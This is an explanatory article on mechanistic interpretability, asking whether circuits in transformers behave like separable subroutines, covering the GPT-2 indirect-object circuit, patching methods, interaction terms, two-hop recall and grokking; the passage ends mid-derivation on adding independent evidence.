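# Circuits as Subroutines in Neural Networks, and Where the Division into Separate Circuits Breaks Down

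## What a circuit is, and what calling it a subroutine would require

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network, usually a small part, that researchers hold responsible for one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or recognising a dog's head in a photograph. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that studies a network's weights and internal activity to try to work out what it computes. People in the field often compare this work to recovering source code from a compiled program. The comparison suggests a stronger claim, the subroutine picture, which could be false even if circuits exist. In this picture, a network consists of circuits in the way a program consists of subroutines, and each circuit is a separate piece with one job that an engineer can delete, reuse or recombine without rewriting the rest.

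### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, as a candidate for the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 1 to every logit changes nothing. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

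The residual stream runs between input and output as a long vector of numbers at each token position. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. It does no processing itself, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel.

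Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and every earlier one. The match between query and key determines how much weight, or attention, each source position gets. The head then takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors from those positions and writes a transformed version into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues showed that where a head reads from and what it copies depend on different products of its weight matrices, so researchers can study the two separately. They also showed that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add. The MLP block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider layer of neurons, applies a nonlinear function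 to each neuron, and projects the result back into the stream.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a certain angle or the fact that a name has occurred before. Researchers usually take a feature to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, which may be just a single neuron.

### Circuits as subgraphs

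Every component adds its output to what all later components read, so each component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. The network can therefore be treated as a graph in which the nodes are components and an edge runs from each component to each later one. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that connects the input to the logits and accounts for one behaviour.

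The idea of a circuit is older than its use on language models. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, an image classifier with roughly 10,000 neurons. Their circuits consisted of features and the weights between them, and they read algorithms directly off those weights. A detector for curves of one orientation takes positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, laid out along the curve, and negative weights from detectors of the opposite orientation. In later layers, the network handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads through two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other over three layers and then feed neurons that respond to both. Their car example fits the subroutine picture less well, because one neuron detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, but the next layer spreads the car feature over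 neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues named this superposition.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers a year later, starting with models of at most two layers and no MLP blocks. They found induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. After a sequence A B … A, such a head raises the logit of B. Researchers studying larger models mostly kept the word "circuit", but the nodes are now often whole heads and MLP blocks. These are coarser units than features, and a head may do more than one thing.

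### The indirect-object circuit

The most studied circuit in any language model, according to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), is in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how the model continues sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, and that name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, a gap that makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong name. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task as a test case, partly because the answer is a single token and partly because there is so much earlier circuit work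 for comparison.

A person could solve the task by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and answering with the one that's left. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that together do roughly this.

The process starts at the second "John", where three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first "John" and write into the stream that the name is repeated and where it first appeared. A second route provides the same information. At "went", the word after the first "John", two previous-token heads record that the preceding word was "John". Four induction heads at the second "John" then match that record, attend to "went", and also write where the first "John" was.

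Next, at the final word "to", four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend mainly to the second "John" and pass this information to the queries of later heads. They send two signals, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid, and the position signal has the larger effect.

The later heads are three name movers, which attend to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the output. The S-inhibition signal reduces their attention to "John", so they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59. To test whether these heads copy, Wang and colleagues simulated perfect attention to a name and examined each head's output. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

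The circuit has 26 heads in total, including two negative name movers, which lower the right name's score, and eight backup name movers, which matter mainly when the regular name movers are disabled. It makes up 1.1% of all possible pairs of a head and a position where that head could act.

This account leaves out the MLP blocks, all of which Wang and colleagues left running. Disabling any single MLP block after the first did little damage, but disabling all of those later blocks at once pushed the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads route information between words, but it doesn't explain the MLP computation they rely on.

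### How researchers find circuits

The basic tool is ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing how the output changes. Something has to replace that contribution, because later components still need an input. Zero is the simplest choice, but later components may depend on the average size of their usual input, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results using zero. They instead replaced each head's output with its mean over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi …". This mean preserves what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name belongs in this place, and removes what varies between them, especially which name appears.

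A more targeted method swaps activations between two runs. One run uses the clean sentence, and the other uses a corrupted version in which the second "John" becomes "Sally", so that "Mary" and "John" are about equally likely. Noising puts activations from the corrupted run into the clean run, and shows which components the behaviour needs. Denoising puts clean activations into the corrupted run, and shows which components are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other. For example, denoising a late component alone can restore the right answer, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier components that feed it. The results also depend on the choice of corrupted sentence, because patching reveals only components that deal with the difference between the two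 sentences. A pair that keeps the names and swaps their roles will miss parts that a pair with entirely new names would reveal.

Wang and colleagues used a finer variant, path patching, which changes what one head sends to one target and leaves the head's other connections alone. Starting from the logits, they found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on back towards the input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates this kind of backward search, testing each connection with a separate run of the model.

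Tens of thousands of runs take a lot of compute, so many researchers now approximate them. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of corrupting an edge as (z′ − z) · ∇L, where z and z′ are the sending component's clean and corrupted outputs, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss (the task score with its sign reversed) with respect to the receiving component's input. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate fails where the loss is flat at the clean input, because the gradient there is near zero even if a large change in the activation would matter. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points (in practice five) on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input, and call the result EAP-IG (IG for integrated gradients). It beat or matched plain EAP on most of their six tasks. But on the indirect-object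 task, circuits from both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's logit difference, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 80%.

### How researchers judge a circuit

Researchers usually first test a candidate circuit for faithfulness by ablating everything outside it and comparing the result with the full model. The indirect-object circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference (3.10 out of 3.56).

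A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which suffices. Each alone is perfectly faithful, but a description that mentions only one is wrong about the model. They test completeness by removing the same set of components from the circuit and from the full model, then checking that the two still behave alike, which should hold for every possible set. It roughly held for randomly chosen sets and for whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers. But a search for the worst case found sets, mixing heads from several groups, for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the entire logit difference. The 26 heads therefore leave out something that the model can use, and because these sets had no obvious meaning, they didn't reveal what was missing.

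Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing superfluous. Wang and colleagues set a low bar for this. For every head in the circuit, they found some set of other heads such that, with those already removed, removing the head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference. Necessity is a simpler criterion that measures how much worse the model does without the circuit. Because any damage to a network hurts performance somewhat, Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the harm done by ablating an equally large random set of components of the same types.

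Miller and colleagues list six choices that affect any ablation score, among them the size of the units, the replacement value, and whether to ablate whole components or single edges. No two of the seven published studies they compared made the same choices. They found that faithfulness scores, including that of the indirect-object circuit, vary a good deal with small changes in method, so a figure like 87% reflects both the circuit and the procedure used to test it.

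*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) sets out a stricter version of the ideal, with three tests. The circuit and the full model should outscore each other equally often. When the circuit is removed, the remainder's performance on an example should be statistically independent of the full model's. Every edge in the circuit should be necessary. Two circuits written by hand into a transformer passed all three tests. Of the four circuits that researchers had discovered in trained models, none passed all three, and the indirect-object circuit failed every one. The discovered circuits still did far better than random subgraphs of the network, so they are real structure, but they are not as cleanly separated as designed code.

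### Five tests for a subroutine

These measures show whether a circuit explains one behaviour well. Calling circuits subroutines is a stronger claim, about how the whole network divides up. It requires five conditions, and a circuit can meet some of them without meeting the others.

1. Removing the circuit harms only its own job. Deleting a sorting routine breaks everything that relies on sorting and nothing else. The relevant measure is specificity: Li and Subramani compare the accuracy a task loses when they ablate its own circuit with the average loss when they ablate other tasks' circuits. They found circuits of heads and MLP blocks that were necessary for their task and hardly specific to it. Damage to a second task does not settle the matter, however, since both tasks may need the same job done.

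2. The circuit works alone. Faithfulness measures this, in a diluted form. The components outside the circuit still supply their averages, and in the indirect-object case the MLP blocks go on computing as usual.

3. Other parts of the network can reuse the circuit through a stable interface. A subroutine takes inputs and returns outputs of a known form, whatever program calls it. The equivalent in a network would be a direction in the residual stream with the same meaning in every context, so that one circuit's output could serve any circuit that reads that direction. GPT-2 small gives mixed signs here. The name movers copy names quite generally, but the induction heads, which elsewhere predict the next token of a repeated sequence, serve in this circuit to point at a position.

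4. Circuits combine predictably. Someone who knows what circuit A does to the output and what circuit B does should be able to work out the effect of both together. Addition would be the simplest rule.

5. The division is unique. Two competent researchers should arrive at the same parts. In a program the author has settled this by writing the source code, while training leaves no such record behind. Hanna and colleagues point out that many different circuits can reach a given level of faithfulness, and they expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be relatively unique. They could not confirm this for their own circuits, because completeness is so costly to test.

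The model with two identical parallel circuits shows that a circuit can meet one of these conditions and fail another. Each circuit can perform its task alone, but removing either one doesn't impair the model's performance on that task or any other.

### The interaction term

Predictable combination can be given a number. Let f(a, b) be the output of a network with two parts, where a = 1 means that part A is intact, a = 0 that it is ablated, and likewise b for part B. The interaction term is

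I = f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0).

If I is zero, the effect of having both parts equals the effect of A alone plus the effect of B alone. Three small functions show the possibilities. ReLU, a common nonlinearity in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

| a | b | a + b | ReLU(a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
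| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction term | | 0 | +1 | −1 |

In the sum, each part contributes 1 regardless of the other. With ReLU(a + b − 1), the output is nonzero only when both parts are present. With min(1, a + b), either part is enough, and the other adds nothing.

A nonzero term means that dividing the effect between the parts requires a convention. Suppose the two parts of ReLU(a + b − 1) together produce an output of 1. Removing either part from the intact system loses the full 1, so contributions measured by removal add up to 2. Adding either part to an empty system gains nothing, so contributions measured by addition add up to 0. For min(1, a + b), the sums are 0 by removal and 2 by addition. With two parts, the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out joint gains, averages the two measurements and gives each part one half.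 But it does this for both functions, so the averaged credit doesn't distinguish a pair in which both parts are indispensable from a pair in which either is redundant.

The same arithmetic explains why noising and denoising can give different results. If 0 stands for a corrupted activation, noising A in the clean run measures f(1, 1) − f(0, 1), and denoising A in the corrupted run measures f(1, 0) − f(0, 0). These results differ by I.

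The value of I also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Suppose two parts each add 2 to the logit difference between two candidate answers that start out equally likely. In logits, the interaction term is 0. In probabilities, the right answer goes from 50% to 88% with one part and to 98% with both, so the interaction term is −0.28. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for a similar reason. Components write into the residual stream by addition, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of the stream's final state.

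In the indirect-object circuit, the S-inhibition heads output a name signal and a position signal whose effects on the logit difference very nearly add. Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in those heads' outputs from altered sentences. The logit difference was 3.55 with both signals intact, 2.45 with the name signal randomised, −0.99 with the position signal reversed, and −1.96 with both changes. The interaction term is therefore 3.55 − 2.45 + 0.99 − 1.96 = 0.13, which is small compared with the total change of 5.51. Judged by how predictably their effects combine, the signals are about as separate as one could reasonably ask, but the same four heads carry both, so a circuit with whole heads as its nodes cannot separate them.

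## Sequential composition: one circuit's output as another's input

The two signals from the S-inhibition heads act on the output in parallel, which is why their effects nearly add. Other parts of the indirect-object circuit work in sequence. The name movers can't avoid copying "John" until earlier heads have detected that the name occurs twice. Programs routinely pass one subroutine's return value to the next in the same way. In a residual network, however, sequential and parallel routes run through the same weights, and the consequences can be seen in a network with only two layers.

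### Expanding a network into paths

Suppose that layer A reads a vector x and adds Ax to it, and that layer B then reads the sum and adds its own output. If both layers are linear, A and B are matrices, and

(I + B)(I + A)x = x + Ax + Bx + BAx,

where I now stands for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each term is a path from input to output. Ax and Bx are parallel paths, since each would exist without the other layer. BAx is a sequential path, B's response to what A wrote. Layer B has only one set of weights, and Bx and BAx both use it, so deleting those weights removes both paths at once.

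Take x = 1, A = 1 and B = 2.

| Layers in place | Remaining terms | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 | 6 | 0 |
| B only | 1 + 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A only | 1 + 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Removing each layer separately lowers the output by a total of 7, but removing both together lowers it by only 5. The difference is BAx, the interaction term between the two layers, which equals 2. It disappears when either layer is removed, so adding the two separate drops counts it twice. Path patching avoids the double count because it can block A's output from entering B while leaving it in the stream. The output is then 4, and the drop of 2 is due only to BAx.

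A network with n such layers has 2ⁿ paths. GPT-2 small has 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers, so it has about 16.8 million paths, even without splitting the attention layers into heads.

The expansion is exact only for linear layers. If B applies ReLU to its input, and reads −1 from the original vector and 2 from A, its output is ReLU(−1 + 2) = 1. Applying ReLU to the two inputs separately would give ReLU(−1) + ReLU(2) = 2. B's response to A therefore depends on what else is in the stream, so the output has no separate term for the path through A. MLP blocks in transformers apply a similar function, so Elhage and colleagues could not expand through them. Attention is also nonlinear, but they worked around this by running the model once, recording how much each position attends to every other, and holding those patterns fixed in a second run. In a model with only attention layers, the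 logits are then a linear function of the tokens, and the expansion holds for that input.

Layer normalisation, which rescales the stream's vector to a standard size before a block reads it, causes a subtler problem. Elhage and colleagues set it aside because it can be merged into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling factor that varies with the input. But this factor links components that are otherwise unrelated. If two components write perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, their sum has length 5, and rescaling it to length 1 shrinks the first contribution to 0.6. Without the second component, the first contribution would have length 1 after rescaling.

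The idea of expanding a network into paths is older than the transformer. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, applied it to image classifiers whose modules, like a transformer's layers, add their outputs to a running sum. They trained a network with 54 modules on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and then deleted single modules. Deleting a module that reduces the image's resolution did modest harm, and deleting any other made no noticeable difference. In VGG, an older design in which each layer sees only the output of the one before, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Veit and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of paths, since a deletion leaves half of the residual network's 2⁵⁴ paths intact but breaks the only path in VGG. They also retrained the residual network using only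 23 of its modules for each batch of images, so that no path through more than 23 modules ran during training. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network.

They concluded that residual networks behave like ensembles, in which many shallow networks make predictions that are then combined. The comparison overstates how independent the paths are. Unlike the members of an ensemble, the paths share weights, and because the modules are nonlinear, deleting one changes what all the later ones receive and compute. Deleting ten modules still left 2⁴⁴ paths, but the error rose to around 20%, more than three times the original figure. The experiments do show that later modules tolerate moderate changes in their input and that average accuracy rarely depends on one long chain of modules, but a particular answer may still depend on one.

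### How attention heads build on one another

An earlier attention head can influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. The indirect-object circuit contains all three. Previous-token heads influence the keys of induction heads, induction heads influence the values of S-inhibition heads, and S-inhibition heads influence the queries of name movers.

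V-composition is the simplest case because two heads that move information in sequence act like a single head. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous token act like one head that copies from two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' attention patterns, and its copying matrix is the product of their copying matrices. Q- and K-composition don't reduce to a single head, because the earlier head changes where the later one attends.

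Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, rely on K-composition. Suppose a text contains "blue lamp" and later "blue" again. In an early layer, a previous-token head at "lamp" attends to "blue" and writes into the stream at "lamp" that the previous word was "blue". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "blue" forms a query from the current token and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. The key at "lamp" now includes the record of "blue", so it matches the query. The head attends to "lamp" and copies it, raising the logit for "lamp" as the next token.

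In the algebra, the attention score between the current position i and an earlier position j gains a term

tᵢᵀ W tⱼ₋₁,

where tᵢ is the vector of the token at i, tⱼ₋₁ that of the token just before j, and W a product of weight matrices from both heads. If W responds to identical tokens, the score is high wherever the current token occurred one position earlier. When there is no earlier occurrence, the head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues also gave the heads random tokens in repeated sequences, and the mechanism still worked. It therefore doesn't depend on knowing which words usually follow which, and can continue patterns that training never contained.

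The induction head makes the prediction, but it can't attend to the right token without the previous-token head. A researcher who looked only at direct effects on the logits would miss the earlier head, and one who ablated each head in turn would count the same prediction twice, as happens with BAx in the two-layer example.

The amount of composition in a model is also easy to underestimate. Elhage and colleagues measured it by multiplying the matrix with which one head writes by the matrix with which a later head reads, then comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. They first reported that a two-layer model had significant composition only between a single previous-token head and the induction heads. They later found a bug in the code, and the corrected figure shows more composition, with two induction heads also reading from a head that attends to the last several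 tokens.

### Two-hop recall

In two-hop recall, a model is meant to look up one fact and use it to look up another, without writing down the intermediate answer. Someone completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" would first think of Texas and then of Austin. A model could take the same two steps or use a memorised direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found both a two-step path and a direct one in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it was prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They replaced the model's MLP neurons with a more interpretable stand-in and drew an attribution graph, a map of which features activate which others on one prompt. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates a separate group that promotes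 naming a capital. The Texas and capital features together promote "Austin". Another edge goes straight from the Dallas features to "Austin".

The graph describes the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the model itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but largely didn't affect the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

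In the Sacramento test, the second lookup accepts a state that the first lookup did not supply, much as a subroutine accepts a new argument. This is good evidence for a reusable interface, but the interface has limits. Lindsey and colleagues had to inject some replacements that weren't American states more strongly before the answer changed, which they take as a sign that those replacements fit the circuit less naturally. The direct edge also means that a correct "Austin" does not by itself show that the two-step path produced it. The case shows only that such paths exist. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those successes.

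Direct associations may also matter when a model learns to answer two-hop questions. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) fine-tuned pretrained models on such questions and filtered the test set by bridge entity, the entity that links the two facts. Across models, success depended on raising the probability of the final answer given the subject. A model can therefore get better at two-hop questions while strengthening a direct link between the subject and the answer.

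### Second hops that come too late

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for the two steps on a larger scale. They built 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. For each model, they dropped questions it could answer from a shortened prompt, such as "The spouse of Imagine is", because those needed no two-step reasoning. They then compared questions the model answered correctly with questions where it got each hop right separately but the combination wrong.

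To see when an entity became available, they took the vector at one position and layer and inserted it into a different prompt, which made the model describe what the vector represented. They could read the bridge entity at the end of the phrase "the performer of Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it answered correctly. They looked for the answer at the last token of the prompt, where it usually appeared in later layers. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first became readable.

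| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, solved | Bridge entity, failed | Answer, solved | Failures fixable by back-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% |

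Biran and colleagues suspected that failures occur when the first hop finishes too late, because the remaining layers may not hold the fact that the second hop needs. LLaMA 3 8B fits this explanation well. In failed cases, the bridge entity appeared three layers later than in solved ones, but information left its position about three layers earlier, at layer 7.5 on average instead of 10.2. The later position may therefore have received information before the bridge entity appeared. The other models fit less consistently, and in two of the six the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in failed cases.

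Back-patching tests the idea more directly. The researcher records a vector at a late layer, reruns the same prompt and inserts the vector at the same position in an earlier layer, so that the intervening layers process it again. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of failures, depending on the model and the position. (The table gives the better of the two positions.) Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixable if any combination of source and target layer worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 combinations. The figures are therefore an upper limit on what a fixed choice of layers could achieve. They still show that, in many failures, the model contained what it needed to finish the task, but in layers that had already run.

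A program can call the same lookup routine twice, but a transformer runs each layer only once per forward pass (the computation that produces one token). A step that begins in layer 20 therefore can't look up a fact stored in layer 8 and needs another copy of it in layer 20 or later.

Later work suggests that this difficulty is common, at least in small and medium-sized models. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which models retrieved the bridge entity correctly but their higher layers often did not use it. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), researchers pretrained models of several designs and asked them for a birth year that they could find only by first identifying another person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on the one-hop version. On the two-hop version, most stayed close to random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters,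 trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text. Eight billion parameters is modest by late-2026 standards, so the result shows roughly the scale at which the ability begins to emerge, but does not establish a limit for larger models.

### Composition and comparison in grokked transformers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed why the second lookup needs its own copy, using small transformers that they trained from scratch on invented facts. (This Wang is not the first author of the indirect-object study.) The training data covered 2,000 entities, each with 20 random facts in the form "entity, relation, entity". The researchers trained the model on all 40,000 of these atomic facts but built the two-hop training examples from only 95% of them. They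 could then test whether the model answered new two-hop questions about facts it had seen in other combinations, and whether it answered two-hop questions about the 5% it had seen only alone.

With 7.2 two-hop examples per atomic fact, the eight-layer model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but it then answered at most 9.2% of the new questions of the first kind correctly. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of them correctly, a delayed generalisation that researchers call grokking. It showed no sign of success on the second kind, even after 2 million steps.

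Wang, Yue and colleagues found the circuit by replacing internal states with states from altered inputs and checking whether the prediction changed. Layer 5 divides the computation into two stages. The layers below it look up the first fact and store the bridge entity at the position of the first relation, while the second relation remains at its own position. The layers above it combine the bridge entity with the second relation and look up the second fact.

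The second stage failed on the held-out facts because the upper layers had not stored them. Training favors copying a fact into the upper layers only if that fact serves as the second hop in some training example, and none of the held-out facts did. The first stage still worked, and at layer 5 the model represented the correct bridge entity and second relation.

They explain the delay by how much each solution has to store. A model that memorises everything must store the 38,000 atomic facts used in combinations plus about 274,000 two-hop answers, or about 312,000 items in all. The staged circuit needs at most two copies of the atomic facts, or 76,000 items. Weight decay, a common training rule that penalises large weights, favours the solution that stores less, and a stronger penalty did speed up grokking. More two-hop examples per fact also sped it up, and with 18 per fact, the model generalised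 before it had finished fitting the training data.

In a second task, the model had to compare two entities, for instance by age. It again generalised only after long training, but this time it also succeeded with facts it had seen only individually. Its lower layers look up both values, each at its own entity's position, and its upper layers compare them. This circuit is also sequential, but the two lookups run in parallel in the same layers, so the model needs only one copy of the facts.

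If missing copies cause the failure in composition, the failure should disappear when the upper layers can use the lower layers' weights. Wang, Yue and colleagues tested this by giving the first four layers and the last four the same parameters. The model then learned to compose the facts it had seen only alone, although more slowly than the others. This experiment is better evidence than the circuit diagram alone because it changed the supposed cause and produced the predicted result.

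*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) questions how closely grokking is tied to the staged circuit, using transformers that share parameters across layers. On familiar kinds of data, models that had not grokked followed the same reasoning path as models that had, so grokking looked more like fitting memorised facts into an existing structure than building a new one. Some models grokked without using the generalising circuit, and some acquired the circuit without grokking. This partly conflicts with the 2024 account, in which a model first memorises answers directly and forms the second stage later. The architectures differ, so each account may be correct for the models it describes. Wang, Yue and colleagues found the bridge entity at layer 5 throughout grokking, which suggests that at least the first stage existed early.

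### Functions defined in the prompt

Copies are needed because the facts are in the weights. When the prompt supplies the rule, a chain of heads can apply it to new material without storing anything. *Circuit explained* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2026) traced such a chain in a transformer with two encoder layers, which read the prompt, and two decoder layers, which produce the answer.

Each prompt assigns colours to symbols and defines functions by example. If B means blue and D means pink, "B S D = pink blue pink" defines S as "second argument, first argument, second argument". If A means red, then "A S B" should give "blue red blue". After training on 10,000 such prompts, the model correctly answered 94% of 2,000 new ones that combined symbols and functions in ways absent from training.

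The circuit converts colours into positions and back. One group of heads finds where each colour in the definition comes from, turning "pink blue pink" into "third symbol, first symbol, third symbol". Another group marks red and blue with the positions of A and B in the question. The output head gets the position it needs through its query and uses its keys to find the colour with that position. Tang and colleagues searched the model's activations for a linear code that identified the function and found none. The circuit is therefore more like an interpreter that carries out whatever definition it is given than a library with one subroutine per function.

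To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the position information of the two arguments at an early head. The output head's attention moved to the other colour, as predicted, but accuracy only fell from 94% to 76%. Two other decoder heads also write answers, and removing any single head made no significant difference. Performance dropped to chance when they wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", because the model always treated the second symbol as the function. They found heads with the same roles in a second model with three encoder and three decoder layers, which scored 96%. In both models, composition means applying a function to new arguments. Feeding one function's result into another, as a program does with nested calls, would need additional mechanisms.

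### How errors and depth limit a chain

Ablating an early circuit may give later ones inputs that never occurred in training. In the two-layer example, removing A does 3 units of damage, 1 from losing A's direct contribution and 2 from losing B's use of it. In a nonlinear network, the unfamiliar input can do further damage by making later components respond badly. Replacing the early circuit's output with its average reduces this further damage but can't eliminate it, since the average needn't resemble the output for any actual input. The measured damage can therefore exaggerate the early circuit's importance.

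Errors also accumulate along a chain. If five steps each work 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five work 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. If the errors aren't independent, the figure could range from 50%, if each step fails on different inputs, to 90%, if they all fail on the same ones. The model may be right more often than the chain is, because a direct association like the one between Dallas and Austin can supply the answer when a step fails.

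In two-hop recall, though, accuracy on the separate steps is a poor predictor of accuracy on the whole task. Models would score about 98% on the birth-year task in *Physics of Language Models* if it were just two independent lookups at 99.1% each, but the best scored about half that. In Biran and colleagues' failed cases, the model likewise answered both hops correctly when asked about each one separately. In both studies, the models had trouble connecting the steps.

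Depth sets a harder limit, because a chain within one forward pass can't have more steps than the network has layers to run them, and a single lookup may take several layers. Each additional hop may also need another copy of the relevant facts in later layers. Writing out the intermediate answer avoids both problems, because the next pass starts again from the first layer with that answer in the text. Biran and colleagues expect this to work far better than back-patching when the only goal is correct answers. Depth within a pass still matters. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that manages two hops per written step could in principle follow a chain twice as long in the same number of steps.

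Some inferences that seem to need a long chain of steps can be done in a few, which fit into one forward pass. *Which Relations Can Be Generalized Implicitly?*, a forum post, describes a matching game with eight sets, each containing one item from each of six categories, such as an animal, a colour and a number. A small language model trained on some of the links between items could infer others, for example that "dog" goes with "five" because both go with "red". It did not generalise from 6 training links, generalised in some runs with 12, and generalised properly with 24. In a toy version with meaningless tokens, a linear classifier could identify an item's set from the model's activations. The model can therefore go from "dog" to its set and from the set to "five", however many links separate the two in the training data.

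The post contrasts this with a 2025 finding by Balesni and colleagues that language models trained on two separate facts generally can't combine them without writing out an intermediate step. A chain of relatives, such as John's father's sister's landlord, has no equivalent of the set, so every added relation needs another lookup. The post conjectures that transformers learn to solve a problem in one pass only when a few rules can solve it in a bounded number of steps. The evidence is thin, and the author has since reported a serious flaw in the post's section on mathematical groups. But the conjecture fits the grokked transformers, which could compare any two entities after one round of lookups but could not compose facts they had seen only in isolation.

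## Parallel circuits that add evidence for an answer

The direct link from Dallas to Austin and the two-step path through Texas both raise the logit of "Austin". When circuits run in parallel like this, with neither using the other's output, their contributions to the logits add, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation. Of the ways circuits combine, this one should best fit the view of circuits as subroutines. It is also statistically justified, because adding logits is the correct way to combine independent evidence.

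### Why independent evidence adds

Consider a yes-or-no question, such as whether a photograph shows a cat. Let o₀ be the prior odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no before anyone looks at the picture. One circuit examines the ears and another the nose. By Bayes' rule, the evidence E₁ from the ears changes the odds to

o₁ = o₀ × P(E₁ | yes) / P(E₁ | no),

and the nose gives o₂ in the same way. Now suppose that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer. Among cats, the ears then carry no information about the nose, and the same holds among animals that aren't cats. The two likelihood ratios, o₁/o₀ and o₂/o₀, can therefore be multiplied:

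posterior odds = o₀ × (o₁/o₀) × (o₂/o₀) = o₁ × o₂ / o₀.

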